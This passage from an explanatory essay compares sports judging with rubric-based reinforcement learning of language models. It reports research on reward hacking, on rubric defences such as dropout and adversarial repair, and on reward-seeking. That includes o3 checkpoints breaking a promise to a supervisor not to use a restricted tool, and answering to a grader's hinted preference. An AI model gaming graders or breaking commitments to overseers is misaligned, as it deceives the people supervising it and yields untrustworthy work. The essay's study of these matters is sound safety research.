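Developers usually keep the same rubrics throughout a training run, which gives the policy a stable target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the target at every training step by randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria and calculating the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria so that their scores remain comparable.

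Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, scored each model's answers to separate test questions. The table shows the average of the reference judge's scores between steps 400 and 600, out of 100.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% of criteria dropped | About 50% dropped |
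|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran each setting only once, but eleven of the twelve dropout runs beat the matching run without dropout and the other tied, so the benefit is probably real.

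Dropout slowed the reward hacking but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training early would have helped more, because without dropout that model peaked at 67.5 near step 200, about ten points above the later average with dropout. But a developer needs a trustworthy reference judge to know when to stop, and the one used here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much to run as the training judge.

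The method may work because it makes the reward for a single trick unreliable. Suppose two responses each lead their rivals by 6 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 6 and the other by meeting six criteria worth 1 each. If the software drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second is between 2 and 4 on 78% of steps. This noise slows the learning of the first kind of response more than the second.

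By this reasoning, dropout should do less against padding, because a long answer that collects many small credits has the same steady lead as a good answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer their explanation as an intuition they haven't established.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria all assess clear organisation, dropping each one half the time removes all three on only one step in eight. Dropping them together removes them on half the steps, which raised reference scores further at every model size. But leaving out 60% of the medical criteria lowered the largest model's score to half a point below the run without dropout. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses, scored even lower, at 27.0 against 28.2.

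Skating's old compulsory figures used a similar method. Competitors prepared a long list of patterns, and a draw before the event decided which ones they would perform, so they couldn't neglect any. But the skaters knew the result of the draw before they performed, whereas the policy never gets information about which criteria counted. Scoring a random half of a gymnast's elements, chosen after her routine, would be closer to dropout, but an Olympic title could then depend on the draw. Luck matters much less for a policy because it gets thousands of draws.

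### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before the policy exploits them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to attack and repair each rubric in up to seven rounds. An attacker writes a response meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds that the new rubric preserves the other valid criteria.

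In one of their examples, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so a response that also placed the city in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The repaired rubrics identified it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad response. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

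Policies trained on these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the experiment compared finished policies and didn't track whether the training reward diverged from a reference judge's score. GPT-4.1 judged the results and the paper's usual verifier was GPT-4.1-mini, so the two may miss some of the same flaws.

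The ImpossibleRubrics experiments by Qin and colleagues give a reason to test rubrics and not just ask for better ones. Telling the rubric writer to guard against unsupported claims did not close the loopholes. Rubrics based on a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims did much better. Claude Opus exploited none of these on 45 difficult questions, while the most robust ordinary rubric writer still failed on 36% of them. Good rubrics are therefore possible even for such questions, but somebody has to work out in advance what an honest answer may claim. In this study, one of the researchers checked every list by hand.

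Sports also test new systems in advance. Taekwondo tried its sensors at an event in 2007, two years before it required them at the World Championships. But a coach who discovers a loophole at a test event has good reason to keep quiet until a medal is at stake. That incentive is absent when a developer instructs a language model to attack a rubric, so advance testing may work better in AI training than in sport. A federation could get some of the same benefit by paying retired coaches to find loopholes in a draft code.

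### Revising rubrics during training

Periodic code revision has a direct counterpart in AI training. Qin and colleagues cite three methods, EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO, that change the rubrics or the evaluator while the policy is learning. Gymnastics revises its code every four years, and a revision can devalue a gymnast's best element. A developer using one of these methods doesn't have to wait that long or worry about that effect on an athlete.

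The revisions have to come quickly. One of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted took hold in under 20 training steps, so a developer who reviewed the rubrics every 100 steps could miss the change and then have to undo a habit that training had already reinforced. Unlike a skating coach, the developer can return to an earlier saved version of the policy, which may be easier than training the habit away.

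A changing rubric also makes progress harder to measure. If the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after a revision, the policy may have got worse or the rubric may have become stricter. Skating totals from before and after 2018 are hard to compare for the same reason. Yang, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using the full, unchanged rubric for every evaluation, while the training reward uses a different selection of criteria at each step.

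## Where does the comparison between athletes and AI systems fail?

When a federation revises its scoring code, it changes what athletes have to do to win. A developer who revises a rubric changes only what the policy is rewarded for, because a wrong answer to a medical question stays wrong under any rubric. Athletes and policies also differ in how many scored attempts they make, what constrains them and what they know about their judges. Depending on the difference, the comparison with sport can make AI training look safer or more dangerous than it is.

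### Rules that define quality

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that a game's rules help to create its goal. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but that wouldn't be golf. This account fits judged sports less well. In *The Aesthetic in Sport* (1974), David Best contrasted sports like football, where a goal counts however clumsily the player scores it, with sports like gymnastics and diving, where the manner of performance is part of the aim. Suits later argued, in *Tricky Triad* (1988), that diving and gymnastics are performances rather than games. Divers try to come close to an ideal, and judges estimate how close they came.

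The people who run a judged sport partly decide what counts as a good performance. Zagitova won the Olympics with a free skate that had every jump in the second half, which may have made it lopsided. Critics can appeal to an ideal of balance that the rules failed to capture, and the ISU can change the rules for future competitions. But evaluators can't make an AI system's factual claims true by scoring them highly. The ivermectin answer in Qin and colleagues' experiment scored 100 out of 100 with no evidence behind it.

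A federation can also deal with an unwanted move by allowing it, as the ISU did with somersaults. AI developers can't do the same with an answer that recommends a dangerous drug dose, because the dose is dangerous however the answer is scored. The comparison with sport therefore understates how serious reward hacking is when an answer can be false. It is closer for short stories and letters of condolence, because their quality depends largely on readers' taste.

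AI developers can also use software to test whether a proof or a piece of code works, but skating has no test outside the judging panel for whether a programme deserved 9.25 for composition. For proofs and code, the comparison with sport therefore makes hacking look harder to detect than it is.

### Hundreds of thousands of scored attempts

A skater who performs before judges 40 times a year for 15 years gives 600 scored performances. A modest training run of 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt, produces 512,000 scored responses. The skater learns more from each attempt because she practises in between with a coach who has read the scoring rules, and she can copy what worked for her rivals. The AI system may use many of its attempts just to find, by chance, what scores well.

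The classic measurement of what heavy optimisation does to quality comes from Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimised policies against the proxies, and watched what happened to the gold score. For reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

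gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's responses have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, with a gain of 1.8. By d = 9, the gain has shrunk to 1.1.

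Larger policies gained less from this training than smaller ones but overoptimised by about as much. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given distance from it, but produced no measurable improvement in the gold score.

The curve also helps show how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a performer makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.4 for the skater's 600 attempts and 12.1 for the policy's 512,000. With 850 times as many attempts, the policy reaches a KL divergence little more than twice the skater's by selection alone. Training can go much further because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Athletes also build on earlier seasons, but they get far fewer rounds.

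*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula also fits methods that adjust the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, the obvious possible cause, didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. But both papers describe training against a fixed set of preferences. Newer experiments with rubrics have produced several different shapes, so a developer can't use the 2022 curve to predict where a new run will peak. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model barely declined on HealthBench under the strong verifier, while the largest science model in *Rubric Dropout* fell a long way from its peak.

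Most skaters who chased the second-half bonus ended up with programmes that were only slightly unbalanced. A federation can therefore go for years without learning how its scoring rules handle extreme routines, whereas a training run may produce similarly extreme behaviour in an afternoon. Decades of satisfactory use by human judges are weak evidence that a similar scoring rule will work in training.

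### What holds an athlete back?

Harder jumps tire a skater, risk injury and take months of practice, so she can exploit only part of what the code offers. A policy has limits of ability too, and Wang and colleagues' policy was slow to adopt the three-part format that it often failed to produce. But a policy does not get tired, and it can add another disclaimer in a few words. A length limit only partly replaces a programme's time limit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a length limit made the medical answers much shorter but hardly more appropriate.

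If a gymnast gains from a questionable element, every rival coach has a reason to complain. GRPO also compares a policy's responses with one another and favours those that score above average, but it has no way for one response to challenge another's score. The closest equivalent to a rival coach is the attacker in *Rubric Armor*, which searches for responses that earn marks they don't deserve. However, it does this before training, whereas a coach keeps looking throughout the season.

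Spectators can help or harm in both sport and AI. Taekwondo's critics mocked "foot fencing", and the federation kept revising its rules. Nobody watches most of a training run, and the people who use the finished model may not mind how it behaves. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study gave the most accurate version of an assistant lower satisfaction ratings, so pressure from users could make things worse.

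Sanctions deter athletes largely because athletes anticipate them. A skater who knows that an element is illegal can leave it out without having tried it. An AI system in training normally has to produce a bad response and be penalised for it before similar responses become less likely. The exception would be a system that already predicts what its grader penalises.

Experiments show that even with so few restraints, not every model takes every exploit. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model evaluated itself, and found that they often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, had trouble producing the behaviour at all. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the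 researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the hacking to new problems much more readily.

EleutherAI, a research group, suspects that Qwen models tend not to generalise a propensity to hack from one problem to the next. This would reflect how the models learn rather than any sense of sportsmanship. A model's earlier training evidently affects how quickly it finds and spreads an exploit, and no rule in a scoring code has a similar effect on athletes.

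### Does the performer know who is judging?

Athletes know that judges are watching and often know their names. In the dressage study, most riders who had held the horse's nose far behind the vertical in the warm-up stopped doing so in the ring. A policy can exploit a judge without knowing that it is being judged. Saying that a small model plays to the judges therefore credits it with a motive that isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

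Larger models may be different. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested models for reward-seeking, which means behaving according to what they believe their grader wants. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Giving the model a prompt in which it must choose between them doesn't settle which one it serves either, since capable models often recognise the test.

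The researchers changed the models' beliefs instead, by training them further on thousands of invented documents such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was the difference between them:

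grader gap = share of programs with comprehensions when the grader wants them − the same share when users want them

The gap is zero if the two copies write alike, and 100 percentage points if the model always writes what the grader prefers.

The documents had to set two parties against each other. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models generalised from those. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

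Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose habits they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. They then applied the measure to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader's wishes tended to grow during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

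A test of honesty gave more worrying results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

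The belief that honesty would be rewarded changed the late version's behaviour. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, because it was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of them.

This evidence comes from one training run, and the honesty test compares only two points in it. The upward trend also varied between coding evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to repeat the work elsewhere, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

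Sport has no good counterpart to the conflict between a user's request and a grader's preference. A skater is meant to study what the judges want, and she has no user with a separate request. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the research by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The closest case in sport is perhaps dressage, where riders are supposed to protect the horse's comfort but judges may not reward them for it.

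Reward-seeking would also make reference judges less useful. A model that adapts to its likely grader may behave well for any evaluator it can detect, including one it has never trained against.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A skater spends her career under one scoring code, with occasional revisions, whereas developers train a single policy on many kinds of task, each with its own grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during such training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

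An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps to explain why. If a training run has 10,000 scored attempts at one kind of task, a habit that suits only that task can get 10,000 rounds of practice. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific habit gets about 100 rounds. The habit of working out what the grader will check applies to every task, so it can still get all 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

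The result holds only if reasoning about the grader improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The toy model also treats the two approaches as separate, although an AI system that gets better at programming would normally get better at programming for the grader too. One reader objected that arithmetic also generalises widely, so variety should favour any broadly useful skill, including the competence that developers want.

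A trait also has to appear before training can select it. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, even a trait that was associated with good actions couldn't spread if none of the policy's actions displayed it.

Developers could test the prediction by training some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, with equal compute, and comparing their grader gaps. If the prediction holds, judged athletes are a misleading guide to what happens after developers fix a rubric. In skating, capping the second-half bonus ended the all-late programme because the trick worked only under that rule. A model's general habit of working out what graders reward would survive a fix to any one rubric. The model would be more like an experienced coach, who reads each new scoring code to find what earns points, than like a skater.

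### Is the comparison worth making?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that AI researchers should run experiments instead of studying skating. Researchers can plant a known bias in a judge, train the same model twice and change one thing between runs. The ISU changed at least five rules at once in 2018, and nobody can rerun the season to isolate the effect of one change. Much of the evidence from sport is also weak in itself, such as the thousands of diving scores that came from eight random draws. The predictions about fixed and controllable bias follow from the arithmetic of training, so a researcher could have derived them without any evidence from sport. If a finding about Qwen doesn't carry over to GPT-OSS, a finding about figure skaters seems even less likely to carry over to either model.

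The sceptic is right on questions about how a policy finds and exploits a flaw. We can learn more about that from Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted biases than from Olympic judging records, and developers should rely on the experiment where the two disagree.

But the judges in those experiments are usually programs that don't change during the run. The experiments don't include a rater who is worried about losing work, a company that picks the judges of its own product, or a committee repairing a rule in the middle of a scandal. Sports federations have tried reforms on people in such positions for decades, with medals at stake. Hiding skating judges' names was a plausible way to break up deals between them, but there is little evidence that it worked. Boxing's one-second rule gave some bouts to the wrong boxer. A simulation might have revealed the problem in boxing, but it would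 have been much less likely to predict that the International Skating Union would remove judges' identities from score sheets it had already published.

This evidence applies to AI developers only as far as they depend on human judgement and institutions, as they still do when they hire raters, write rubrics and decide which results to publish. Skating has already tried keeping the judges who agree most with their colleagues, so a company that plans to choose its raters this way would do better to start with Lee's study of the judges' marks than with a training run.
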